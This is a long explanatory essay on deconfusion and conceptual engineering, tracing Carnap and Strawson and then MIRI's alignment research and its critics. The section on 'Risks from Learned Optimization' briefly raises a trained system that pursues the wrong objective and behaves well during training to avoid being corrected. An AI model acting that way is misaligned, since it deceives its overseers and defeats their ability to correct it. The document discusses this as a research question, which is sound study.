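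Yudkowsky's explanation makes a claim about brains that may be false, whereas anyone can check how cooks use clocks. But a description of how people use a word can't explain why someone who accepts all of it is still puzzled. In the egg example, I doubt many people would still be puzzled.

Wittgenstein wanted to leave everyday language as it is, so he would not have wanted to replace "warm". But Carnap and Shimi are willing to replace a word that doesn't serve their purpose.

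### Designing concepts

Philosophers who call themselves conceptual engineers agree with Carnap on this point. Herman Cappelen's *Fixing Language* defines their work as assessing and improving our deficient representational devices, such as words and concepts. *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (Chalmers 2020) argues that this definition is too narrow, because it would be odd to define bridge engineering as the repair of bad bridges. Chalmers also includes creating new concepts, and divides the work into designing a concept, evaluating it and getting people to use it, which he calls implementation.

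One of Chalmers's examples of a new concept is epistemic injustice, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced for cases such as a jury that doubts a truthful witness because of her race. An example of changing an old concept is extending marriage to same-sex couples. A country could have given them a new status called a civil union instead, but that status would have lacked the laws and associations already attached to the word "marriage". He thinks old words are often better for practical purposes like this, and new words are often better for theory because they cause less confusion.

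He considers implementation the hardest stage. Cappelen goes further and argues that people have very little control over what their words mean, because meaning depends largely on things outside any speaker's head. Chalmers replies that it is usually enough to change how people use a word. He has occasionally managed this with technical terms in small academic communities, but has failed much more often. Someone who only wants to clear up their own thinking can skip implementation, but a research group can't.

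Shimi admits that conceptual engineering is close to building handles, and gives four reasons for not using the name:

1. Conceptual engineering doesn't seem to him to include building a language or translating from another field.
2. "Engineering" suggests the wrong thing for some of the work. He counts a story about how an AI system might go wrong as a handle, but few people would call writing one engineering.
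3. Some alignment researchers already used "deconfusion" in roughly his sense.
4. Philosophers have argued about conceptual engineering for years, and he didn't want to take on the baggage.

Chalmers's broad definition weakens the reason about languages, because someone who designs a set of basic terms is designing concepts. Translation is harder to fit under that definition, since the clinic manager who borrowed queueing theory didn't design anything. The last two reasons concern only the name, and the last can count against Shimi, because the baggage includes objections that apply to his method whatever he calls it. Other writers on LessWrong use the philosophers' term. One essay there, *Conceptual Engineering*, argues that even if a concept starts out with a regular structure, people soon stretch it and apply it metaphorically to other things.

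### Does an exact replacement change the subject?

The best-known of these objections comes from P. F. Strawson, who wrote about Carnap's method in 1963. He compared it to offering a textbook on physiology to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder (2017), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, thinks that philosophers have quoted such remarks and neglected the argument behind them, which goes roughly like this:

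1. A typical philosophical puzzle is an argument in everyday concepts that seems sound but has an unacceptable conclusion.
2. To solve it, someone has to find the faulty step, or show that the conclusion is acceptable after all, and must also explain why it had seemed otherwise.
3. Scientists design an exact concept for a narrower range of purposes than the everyday one. If someone restates the argument with the exact concept, it no longer seems sound.
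4. This doesn't show which step of the original argument was faulty, or why people found it convincing.
5. So a person who offers only the exact concept has changed the subject, and the original puzzle is unsolved.

Strawson's example is an object that feels warm to one man and cold to another. Suppose it is a lake, and the men have no reason to think that either of them is mistaken. The lake can't be both warm and cold, so it seems to follow that it is neither, and that nothing is ever really warm. If the men talk about temperature instead, they can read 22 °C off a thermometer and avoid this argument, but they still don't know what was wrong with it.

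Carnap replied by comparing everyday language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a machine made for cutting them, and nobody accuses him of avoiding the question of how to use a pocketknife properly. This is a good answer for anyone who needs a more precise language, but the people Strawson described wanted to know why everyday language had misled them.

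The concept of temperature can help them find out, however. Suppose one man has come from the snow with his skin at 15 °C, and the other from a sauna with his at 38 °C. Heat flows from the lake into the first man and out of the second into the lake. Skin responds mostly to gaining or losing heat, so each man is right about what the water is doing to him. The mistake was to treat "warm" and "cold" as conflicting descriptions of the lake alone. It was an easy mistake because people who swim together usually have skin at about the same temperature, and so they agree.

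This satisfies both parts of premise 2, and the explanation would be hard to give without the concept of temperature. So Strawson was wrong if he thought Carnap's exact concepts were irrelevant to such puzzles. But he could reply, I think correctly, that the explanation solved this puzzle and that replacing "warm" solved nothing by itself.

Free will is a harder case. If someone says only that a person could have acted otherwise in the sense that the chess program could have moved its knight, he has changed the subject in the way Strawson describes. Yudkowsky also explains why determinism seemed to leave no room for choice, so he satisfies premise 2 for that part of the puzzle. But people who ask about deserved punishment need "could" for another purpose, and their question is still open.

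Strawson also discussed replacements that stay close to the everyday concept. Someone then has to explain how the two concepts are related. That requires a good grasp of the old one, and a person who has that may not need the new one. Carnap's procedure suggests an answer, because he wanted people to begin by clarifying the old concept informally, with examples, counterexamples and synonyms. A rough grasp of "warm" is enough to see that warmth usually agrees with the thermometer, but not to work out the pressure in a bottle.

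### Does an application help?

Shimi's requirement of an application offers a reply to Strawson, but the reply amounts to conceding that the subject has changed and denying that it matters. An engineer who asks whether a boiler is too hot wants to stop it from exploding, and he loses nothing if he forgets how "warm" puzzles philosophers. Chalmers readily makes the same concession. He says that when philosophers introduce a new word, the answer to Strawson is often "yes, I'm changing the subject", and that the new subject is interesting and important too.

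Someone whose application is the puzzle itself can't give that answer. If a person wants to clarify "warm" only because the lake bothers him, his account must fully meet Strawson's standard. So having an application doesn't refute the objection, but whether the objection matters depends on what the application is.

Deconfusion can be misused, sometimes dishonestly but more often carelessly. Suppose a researcher promises to clear up free will, produces a definition that helps him write planning programs, and then announces that the old problem is gone. He has misled himself with what Shimi calls a motte-and-bailey, switching between two applications instead of two meanings. Writing down the application at the start makes it harder to switch without noticing.

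### Who thought of it first?

Much of the procedure is old. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that in 1771 the mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert recommended five preparations for defining a concept: looking for ambiguities, listing synonyms, collecting examples, counterexamples and neighbouring concepts, asking what purposes the word serves, and tracing its history. A person who bans a suspect word, looks for cases it sorts wrongly and writes down the application is doing at least three of these. The idea of making concepts instead of inheriting them isn't new either. Cappelen and Plunkett's *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* opens with a passage in which Nietzsche urges philosophers to stop accepting concepts as a gift. Thomasson (2021) mentions the possibility that people have been renegotiating their concepts all along without realizing it.

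In March 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who became MIRI's executive director later that year, argued on LessWrong that the site's approach to philosophy had much in common with Quine's naturalism. This is the view that philosophy is continuous with science, so a theory of knowledge must draw on the psychology of how people form beliefs. Eight days later he published a second essay that called philosophy a diseased discipline. He complained that analytic philosophers relied on their intuitions without asking what produces them, and spent too much time on the work of dead predecessors. He exempted some of Quine's followers from the worst of this criticism and credited many of them with knowing that some questions need dissolving. But he thought their work offered less value per page than statistics or cognitive science.

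Prominent philosophers have mostly not responded, probably because few of them read LessWrong. David Chalmers, who does take an interest, told the site's readers that it was "perfectly healthy" for them to ignore most professional philosophy. He was more interested in what philosophers could learn from LessWrong, and asked for a list of the site's contributions that they could use. Whether deconfusion would belong on that list remains an open question.

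The best candidate for a difference is the demand for a mechanism, though even this has precedents. Strawson wanted philosophers to diagnose how a puzzle arises, as premise 2 says. In the eighteenth century David Hume explained why people think one billiard ball *must* move when another hits it. They have seen this happen so often that their minds pass automatically from one event to the other, and they mistake this expectation for something in the balls. Yudkowsky asks for more detail than either of them, enough to check whether a mind that followed the steps would ask the question. Very few philosophers have accepted so strict a rule.

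MIRI also used the method for a less familiar purpose, which was to decide what to work on. It started with a practical danger, asked which concepts were so muddled that nobody could state the problem properly, and put those concepts on its research agenda. Carnap had a similar idea when he made the explication of probability the starting point for a large theory of inductive reasoning, but he started with a concept that scientists were already using successfully. MIRI's researchers also first had to find out what a good definition of a concept such as "agent" or "goal" should achieve, whereas Quine could write that down in one line for the ordered pair.

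## Why did alignment researchers build a programme on deconfusion, and what did it produce?

MIRI looked for muddled concepts because of how it expected AI to develop. In the 2018 update, Nate Soares gives the reasoning in scattered remarks, which come to roughly this:

1. Developers can build AI that is smarter than people without understanding how it works.
2. The more powerful such a system is, the more precisely they need to aim it at the task they intend.
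3. They can't aim it precisely without clear concepts of goals and of optimization, meaning the search for whatever scores best by some measure.
4. Today's concepts are too confused for this.
5. Researchers can't clear up some confusions until they have dealt with others, so the work will take a long time.
6. They should therefore start on the concepts before the powerful systems arrive.

Soares's main evidence for the danger is evolution. It selected for whatever helped genes to spread, but people ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream and video games, and many use birth control. He fears that AI developers could likewise select for one thing in training and get a system that pursues another. The example shows that selection can miss its target, but it supports premise 3 less well, because nobody was overseeing evolution who could have noticed the first signs and changed course.

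The argument is also why MIRI showed little interest in making existing systems more reliable. Soares expected that even after great progress on reliability, powerful AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. This made MIRI's work look odd to outsiders. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without the concept of deconfusion she would find its efforts "mostly inane".

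### The cannonball and the Moon

Yudkowsky made this argument by analogy in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue that MIRI published. It is set in a world where engineers have good aeroplanes but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't arrive there, while Alfonso thinks the pilot could simply steer it.

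Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth knows this, but anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it alarms her that nobody can solve it. She chose cannons because people already have good mathematics for them. A real rocket, with its changing thrust and air resistance, is so complicated that she couldn't even prove it won't fly in a square.

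The solution, which Yudkowsky leaves out, shows what Beth would gain by finding it. A ball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 metres in the first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by about 4.9 metres over the first 7.9 kilometres. So without air, a ball fired at 7.9 kilometres per second would keep falling without getting any closer to the ground. The same idea explains why the Moon stays up and why a spacecraft needs sideways speed as well as height to stay in orbit.

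Beth's colleagues also study "logical undiscreteness", which involves adding up lots of tiny changes. Readers will recognize this as the beginnings of calculus, but Alfonso can't see what it has to do with rockets. MIRI's own work on "tiling agents" (AI systems that build successors with the same goals) and logical uncertainty had puzzled people in a similar way.

Beth also wants exact mathematics because the inventors' rocket designs are too vague for her to prove wrong. When she explains why their rockets would miss the Moon, they reply that their rockets won't do that. If a design is definite, someone can describe a situation in which it fails, and its inventor can try to fix it.

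The dialogue explains MIRI's reasoning better than it supports it. Readers who have heard of Newton know that Beth is asking good questions, but she can't know this herself, and she admits that it is hard to tell in advance which questions will matter. Johannes Kepler, for example, tried to explain the distances between the planets by nesting the five regular solids, which was a dead end. A later reply, *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy*, adds that theory was useful but not sufficient for reaching the Moon.

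### What does "probably" mean in mathematics?

MIRI's most detailed piece of deconfusion is about probabilities for mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) begin with the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved a weaker result about the gaps between primes, they were tempted to become more confident of the conjecture, which raised the question of how much their confidence should increase.

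Standard probability theory can't help, because it leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. One of its rules is that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. Someone who follows the rule must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, she must be certain that it isn't. But if she hasn't calculated it, one in ten seems a sensible probability that it's a 7.

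This is a confusion rather than a missing fact, because even if she looked up the digit, she still wouldn't know what she had meant by "one in ten". If someone tossed a coin in another room, she would have to see it to learn how it landed, and she could then use Bayes' rule to revise her beliefs. But she can work out the digit just by thinking, and the standard theory doesn't cover how beliefs should change when a person thinks.

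Philosophers had known about the problem since at least 1950. Some proposed suspending the rule until someone has proved that *A* implies *B*, but this doesn't settle what probability to give *B* in the meantime.

### A market in sentences

Since nobody knew what a solution would look like, Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 requirements that people had proposed for one. For example, a reasoner should assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7. If she recognizes that two claims can't both be true, their probabilities should total no more than 100 per cent, even before she can prove either. She should also expect her future beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones.

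Another requirement comes from an old argument about betting. If a person's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets on which she is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π could take money from anyone who hasn't, so the person would need to know all of mathematics to be safe. The solution was to require protection only against bookmakers with limited time to calculate.

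It works like a stock market:

1. A slow process proves theorems and publishes them day by day.
2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that works out its orders from the date and the prices so far. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
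4. At the end of each day, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far, and calculate what the trader's holdings would be worth in each.
5. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can make unbounded profits from the market at bounded risk.

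Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on the tenth day, the trader has never had more than 5 dollars at risk. After 1,000 days, it has spent 500 dollars on shares worth 1,000. The trader can keep profiting this way forever, so the market fails the criterion.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it is proven that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proven on its own. If shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for 5 dollars, and the twenty shares must be worth at least 10 dollars together. The criterion therefore requires prices to be consistent with each other as well as with the published theorems.

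It isn't obvious that any market could meet this standard, because a sentence could be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it at 49 cents, since it is then true, but sell it at 50 cents, since it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this paradox by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

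This also lets them construct a suitable market. They list all the efficiently computable traders and combine them into one giant trader, limiting how much each can lose and giving later ones less weight. Each day, the algorithm finds prices at which the giant trader can gain only a tiny amount. If any single trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too, and these prices prevent that.

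### Digits of π that nobody has time to calculate

Now take a series of claims that certain digits of π are 7s. The digits are so far out that nobody can calculate them by the day the market has to price the claims. If there is no efficient way to pick out claims that are more likely than the others to be true, the market's price for the *n*th claim on day *n* approaches 1/10:

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1/10

To see why, suppose the price stayed at 15 cents. A trader could sell one share in each claim. It would receive 15 cents per share and pay out 10 cents on average, because about a tenth of the claims are true. After 10,000 claims, it would have made about 500 dollars. If the price stayed at 6 cents, it could profit by buying instead. The full proof also has to limit the trader's outstanding bets, since it may wait a very long time for each digit.

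If an efficient trader found a pattern, such as a group of positions where 7s were more common, it could make money until the prices reflected the pattern. Once the slow process calculates a digit, the price of the claim about that digit moves towards 0 or 1.

The market can also assign high probability to truths long before anyone proves them. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and nobody can prove this in general. For large enough *n*, the market will assign a probability close to 1 by day *n* that the *n*th output is one of these, even if the program would finish computing it long after that day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy, a careful mathematician, began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough of his earlier ones.

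### What this clarified, and why nobody uses it

Logical induction gives "one in ten" a coherent meaning when it is about a digit of π. It is a betting price, set so that no trader with limited calculating time can make unlimited profit. Logical induction also shows that the argument that she must be certain about the digit was wrong, because the rule about implications applies to the beliefs she would reach if she could think for ever. Until then, her beliefs only need to approach that state without letting such traders exploit her.

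The algorithm meets 12 of the 17 requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to meet only two, that it is computable and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and proved that the other ten follow. Some of the 17 requirements can't be met together. For example, no computable method can have fully consistent beliefs in the limit and also always become certain of a general claim as it sees more and more of the examples.

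The work on logical induction resembles Shannon's work on information, but Shannon proved that only one formula met his requirements. Many markets satisfy the logical induction criterion, and on any particular day they could assign different probabilities to almost any statement.

That is a large part of why the algorithm has no practical use. Its guarantees only cover what happens eventually, and the prices could be nonsense for the first billion days. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a formula gave, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price would stay above 90 per cent, and did the same for 99 per cent and every higher threshold. An unprovable sentence's price never approaches 100 per cent, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by watching its price while searching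 for a proof. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for every sentence, so no such formula exists.

The algorithm also wastes computing time and has no way to prioritise what it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical", and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which states the same criterion more briefly, calls it only a partial solution.

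Soares was excited anyway, because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, and now they could. By that standard, logical induction succeeded. Someone can also write it as a program, which is one good test of whether a confusion has been resolved. But it hasn't yet made AI systems easier to align, which was the intended application.

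### Choosing when a copy is choosing too

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, addresses a confusion about what it means to ask "What if I chose differently?" The chess program in McCarthy's example can consider several moves even though its code determines which one it will make. The question is harder to answer when other things also depend on that code.

Suppose two copies of a program run in separate rooms. Each can take 1 dollar for itself or have 10 dollars sent to the other. According to causal decision theory, which many philosophers favour, a program should consider only what its own action causes. One copy's choice can't affect the other's, and taking the dollar always leaves a copy 1 dollar richer than sending would, so both take it and get 1 dollar each. According to functional decision theory, the program should instead pick whichever output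 of the shared code would have the best results. If the code outputs "send", both copies send and each gets 10 dollars.

Functional decision theory clarifies the disagreement by separating two things a person could imagine changing, a single action or the procedure that produces it. This replaces one confusion with a narrower one about what would follow if the procedure had a different output. The procedure has only one output, so a different one is logically impossible, and there is no generally accepted way to work out what would follow from something logically impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues included sensible answers to such questions among their 17 requirements, but they consider it unclear how well logical induction meets this one.

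### An agent that is part of its world

Textbook models of decision-making usually treat an agent like someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons from outside the game, and nothing in the game can change the player's brain. "Embedded Agency" (2018), by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, addresses the confusion that arises when people apply this model to an agent inside the world it is trying to change. A warehouse robot, for example, is smaller than its surroundings, so it can't hold a complete picture of them. It may also have to predict its own behaviour, and a falling box could damage the computer it thinks with.

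According to MIRI's review of 2018, the essay presents MIRI's earlier research problems as parts of this one difficulty. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make on each problem that year, and he later scored its published work. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area | Its central question | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when it is part of the world it reasons about? | 3 | 2 |
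| Embedded world-models | How can it model a world bigger than itself? | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How can it trust a more capable successor? | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How can it stop its own parts from working against it? | 2 | 2 |
| Other | | 2 | 2 |

No area did better than he had predicted. But MIRI kept more of its research private than he had expected, so the scores don't measure all of its progress. "Embedded Agency" gives newcomers a reason to care about several strange-looking puzzles by showing that they have a common source, but it doesn't solve any of them.

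### Whose goal is it?

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, deals with an ambiguity in the phrase "the system's goal". Suppose developers train a program to leave mazes by rewarding it whenever it reaches the exit, and every exit in training has a green door. The program might learn to look for exits or for green doors, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. In a new maze that contains a cupboard with a green door, a program that looks for green doors might plan a good route to the cupboard.

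The paper separates the objective that developers train for from the objective, if any, that the trained system itself pursues. This divides alignment into two questions: whether the reward matches what the developers want (*outer alignment*), and whether the system's own objective matches the reward (*inner alignment*). If the program goes to the cupboard, rewriting the reward more clearly won't necessarily help, because the reward was right. The developers need mazes with doors of other colours.

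Soares's example of evolution and ice cream had the same structure, but the paper gave researchers words for its parts. They could then ask more specific questions, such as whether a system with the wrong objective might behave well during training to avoid being corrected. Of the five people who wrote the paper, only Garrabrant was an established MIRI researcher. Hubinger was an intern, and the other three were outside collaborators.

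The distinction works best if a trained system contains something like a search guided by an objective. If the maze program has only a collection of habits, asking what its "real" goal is may be as empty as asking whether an odd blue egg is really a blegg.

### What reward does

Alex Turner, who didn't work for MIRI, cleared up a related confusion in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In reinforcement learning, developers give a program a number, the reward, after it acts. People often assumed that a program trained this way would want reward. Turner argued that this doesn't follow from how the common training methods work.

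Suppose a program goes left or right with equal probability. It goes left, finds a coin and gets a reward of 1. The training method then strengthens whatever in the program led it to go left. With a simple version of the method and a step size of 0.1, the probability of going left rises from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. The calculation uses the reward to change the program, but doesn't insert a desire for reward. After many such changes, the program might pursue coins, go left out of habit or do something else.

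People had used the word "reward" for both a tool for shaping the program and a thing the program might aim for. Turner separated the two without new mathematics, by looking carefully at what an existing formula does. A system that understands its own training might still come to aim for reward, and some programs choose their actions by predicting how much reward each will bring. But someone who predicts that a particular system will pursue reward now has to explain how it would come to do so.

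### What became of MIRI's programme

In 2017, MIRI began a new set of projects alongside its mathematical work. It hoped to find foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. The projects involved writing software, so MIRI could hire engineers as well as the rare mathematicians it had depended on. In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

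MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private, partly because it couldn't tell whether they would help people build more powerful AI. Soares suggested that they might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This makes errors easier to control but doesn't speed anything up, so MIRI could safely publish ideas like that. Probability theory, however, helped researchers invent modern machine learning. Soares also reported that people thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay in the room. He accepted that secrecy would deprive MIRI of useful criticism and make it harder for donors to judge the work.

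By December 2019, MIRI was describing its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the new projects. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares writes that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep focusing on it. A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the problem. MIRI's spending rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, although part of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

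Soares didn't know whether to blame how they had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Outsiders can't tell either, because the work was private. But one reason he gives for stopping is that progress was too slow for the time he thought was left. Urgency had been a reason to start in 2018, but because the work is slow (premise 5) and nobody could move the deadline, it became a reason to give up.

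His verdict covered only the projects that began in 2017, not the older research on agent foundations, which continued. In the same update, MIRI named two new frameworks as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as something people can draw in different places. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way of reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities a reasoner can consider.

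During 2023, MIRI concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, while the public and politicians were taking the danger from AI more seriously than it had expected. In early 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably come before research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. One person at MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was what it did best and that its theoretical experience could help regulators write safety standards.

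None of this makes the earlier results wrong. If Beth's institute had closed for lack of time, a cannonball fired at 7.9 kilometres per second would still have stayed in orbit, and someone else could have used the answer. But logical induction can be a sound answer to its question without showing that MIRI was right to expect such answers to add up to a theory of alignment. The distinction between outer and inner alignment has also helped people who study ordinary neural networks, the kind of system MIRI had hoped to replace.

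MIRI's agent foundations team left the organization later in 2024, and the field now consists mostly of small groups and independent researchers. Some of them met at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2025. Kosoy is still developing her mathematical theory of agents, and Dovetail works on similar questions. Yudkowsky and Soares turned to the general public and published a book in September 2025 arguing that governments should stop the race to build superhuman AI. In 2026, developers still train the most capable systems by gradient descent, without the theory of goals and optimization that MIRI had hoped to provide.

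## Must concepts be clear before experiments can help?

MIRI wanted to clarify concepts before anyone built powerful AI. One objection is that people often can't clarify a concept until experiments have given them the facts. Suppose a gem dealer in 1800 wanted to define "jade". He could have collected examples, described them without using the word, and looked for stones that his definition misclassified, all without discovering that people were using one name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The chemist Alexis Damour showed this in 1863 by analysing samples, and the dealer would then have had to start again.

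If "agent" and "goal" are like "jade", people who worked on them before there were capable AI systems to study may have wasted much of their time.

### A funder's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This research aims at a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and decide, and it includes the work on logical uncertainty and decision theory. Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp argument for it. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed one, then fell back on a simpler version:

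1. Advanced AI will affect the world enormously, and after some point people may be unable to step in and correct it.
2. Developers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. So developers should start by getting such an account.

Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying, and he thought basic science had an outstanding record. But he knew of nobody who had used a complete mathematical description of reasoning to explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. The best-known such description, AIXI, defines an ideal agent that considers every program that might be producing what it observes. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he had found nobody who used it to design a system or prevent a fault. He thought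 that if this kind of theory was going to apply to advanced systems, some of it should already apply to current ones.

He was also troubled that few AI researchers supported the work. He recognized that this was weaker evidence, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

Dewey thought that if MIRI's research matured and people did little other alignment research, it had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping developers. He lowered this to 10 per cent because he thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted some of MIRI's work to continue, partly because few others would fund it.

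Soares replied by softening the third premise. He compared the mistakes he feared to a seemingly minor design decision in the C programming language, made in the early 1970s, about how to mark the end of a piece of text. Attackers were still exploiting the resulting bugs decades later. He didn't think most serious flaws would cause a catastrophe. More often the system wouldn't work, or the developers would see that it was misaligned and be unable to fix it in time. The softer premise makes the argument more believable, but it gives experiments a larger role, since developers would discover many of these flaws by testing.

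Another reader suspected that Dewey's alternative looked better only because it had received perhaps a tenth as much public criticism. Developers have since trained chatbots largely on human examples and ratings, a cruder version of what Dewey had in mind. So he was probably right about which methods would fit the first widely used systems, but that doesn't show the same methods will keep much more capable systems safe.

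### Four reasons for the same research

People have defended MIRI's research for different reasons, and an objection to one may not affect another. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separate four justifications:

| Justification | What the research would achieve | Who has argued for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Useful knowledge about AI safety, whether or not other research matters more | Wei Dai | It may speed up AI development more than it improves safety |
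| Deconfusion | Less confusion about agency, even without a finished theory | Several people at MIRI, including Soares and Yudkowsky | Other research may do this too, and rough ideas may not be enough |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up | Abram Demski, who argues that such a theory is possible | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to use |
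| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do | John Wentworth | As for precise specification |

Dai made both the argument and the objection in the first row, and he gave the objection as a reason for stopping his work on decision theory.

According to the other three justifications, nobody can align AI smarter than humans without this research. Precise specification requires only that people can understand and predict at least one system, while prediction requires that they can understand and predict every system, including a neural network that someone else has trained. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, though some critics seem to have assumed that MIRI was attempting it.

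Dewey's complaint about AIXI is a problem for anyone who promises an exact theory. It doesn't count directly against deconfusion, because a researcher who learns that "the system's goal" has two meanings can design a better test without any axioms.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects that rough ideas can't support further layers of reasoning. A baker can use the rough rule that dough rises faster in a warm kitchen. But if a factory based its oven schedule on that rule, and its delivery timetable on the schedule, small errors in the rule could make deliveries late. Shah doubts that MIRI will ever produce anything exact enough to build on in this way.

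Richard Ngo objects that work on machine learning also clears up confusions, and that work in other fields may too. Someone can therefore accept that alignment needs clearer concepts and still deny that they have to come before experiments.

### A year of trying

Thomas Kwa spent a year, partly full time, on a small team that Soares mentored at MIRI. According to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), much of Soares's method was to take two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible. The team would then work through concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict disappeared.

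Kwa's example of a good conflict comes from researchers in another group, who wanted AI systems to infer what people want from what they do. Theorems show that behaviour doesn't determine what a person wants. A man who walks past a bakery may dislike cake, or he may love it and be on a diet. Yet people are quite good at guessing what others want. Those researchers soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments, but Kwa says his team never reached that stage. It usually dropped a problem as intractable or irrelevant after a few days or months.

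He felt able to analyse a conflict once he had one, but never learned how to find one worth analysing. He also thought the problems were too hard to learn from, because people practising a skill should probably succeed at least half the time.

His teammate Jeremy Gillen learned more in six months there than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. At one point he wanted an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. He built a simple mathematical model, and a colleague noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix this, they had to let the agent predict its own future planning, which led them to some of the problems that motivated logical induction. So a definite model can give researchers some of the feedback of an experiment, although it can't show whether real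 systems resemble it.

Kwa came to doubt that alignment needed much more early deconfusion. He repeated an argument he had heard from the computer scientist David Bau. In the 1940s and 1950s, people tried to explain life from first principles, and John von Neumann worked out that organisms must pass on hereditary information digitally. But X-ray data revealed the structure of DNA, and Kwa thought nearly all progress in biochemistry since then had come from experiments. He also suggested that physicists would easily have discovered relativity if they could have seen the clocks on GPS satellites drift.

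A reader called aysja, who had studied neuroscience, disagreed. Neuroscientists have collected finer and finer data for a century, and many of them say they still barely understand the brain. Without a theory, aysja argued, people don't know which facts to collect. Charles Darwin took more than a year to get from the idea that breeders select animals to the idea that nature does. According to aysja, such breakthroughs are rare because someone has to see the data differently, and missing data are seldom the reason.

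Kwa changed his mind about relativity. Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that describe such clocks by 1904, but it took Albert Einstein to see in 1905 what they implied about time. Kwa didn't change his mind about medicine. He thought researchers already understood the basic mechanisms of cancer, so a cure would depend mostly on experiments and engineering.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

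The history of steam engines seems to support the view that experiments can help before concepts are clear. Mine owners in Cornwall had to bring coal by sea from Wales, so they wanted engines that burned less of it. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, describes how, from 1811, they paid for a monthly report that listed the design of each pumping engine and its "duty", the work it did for a given amount of coal. Engineers could see which designs did best, then copy them and make small changes. Engines improved rapidly until the mid-1840s, mainly because the engineers used steam at higher pressure and let it expand in the cylinder.

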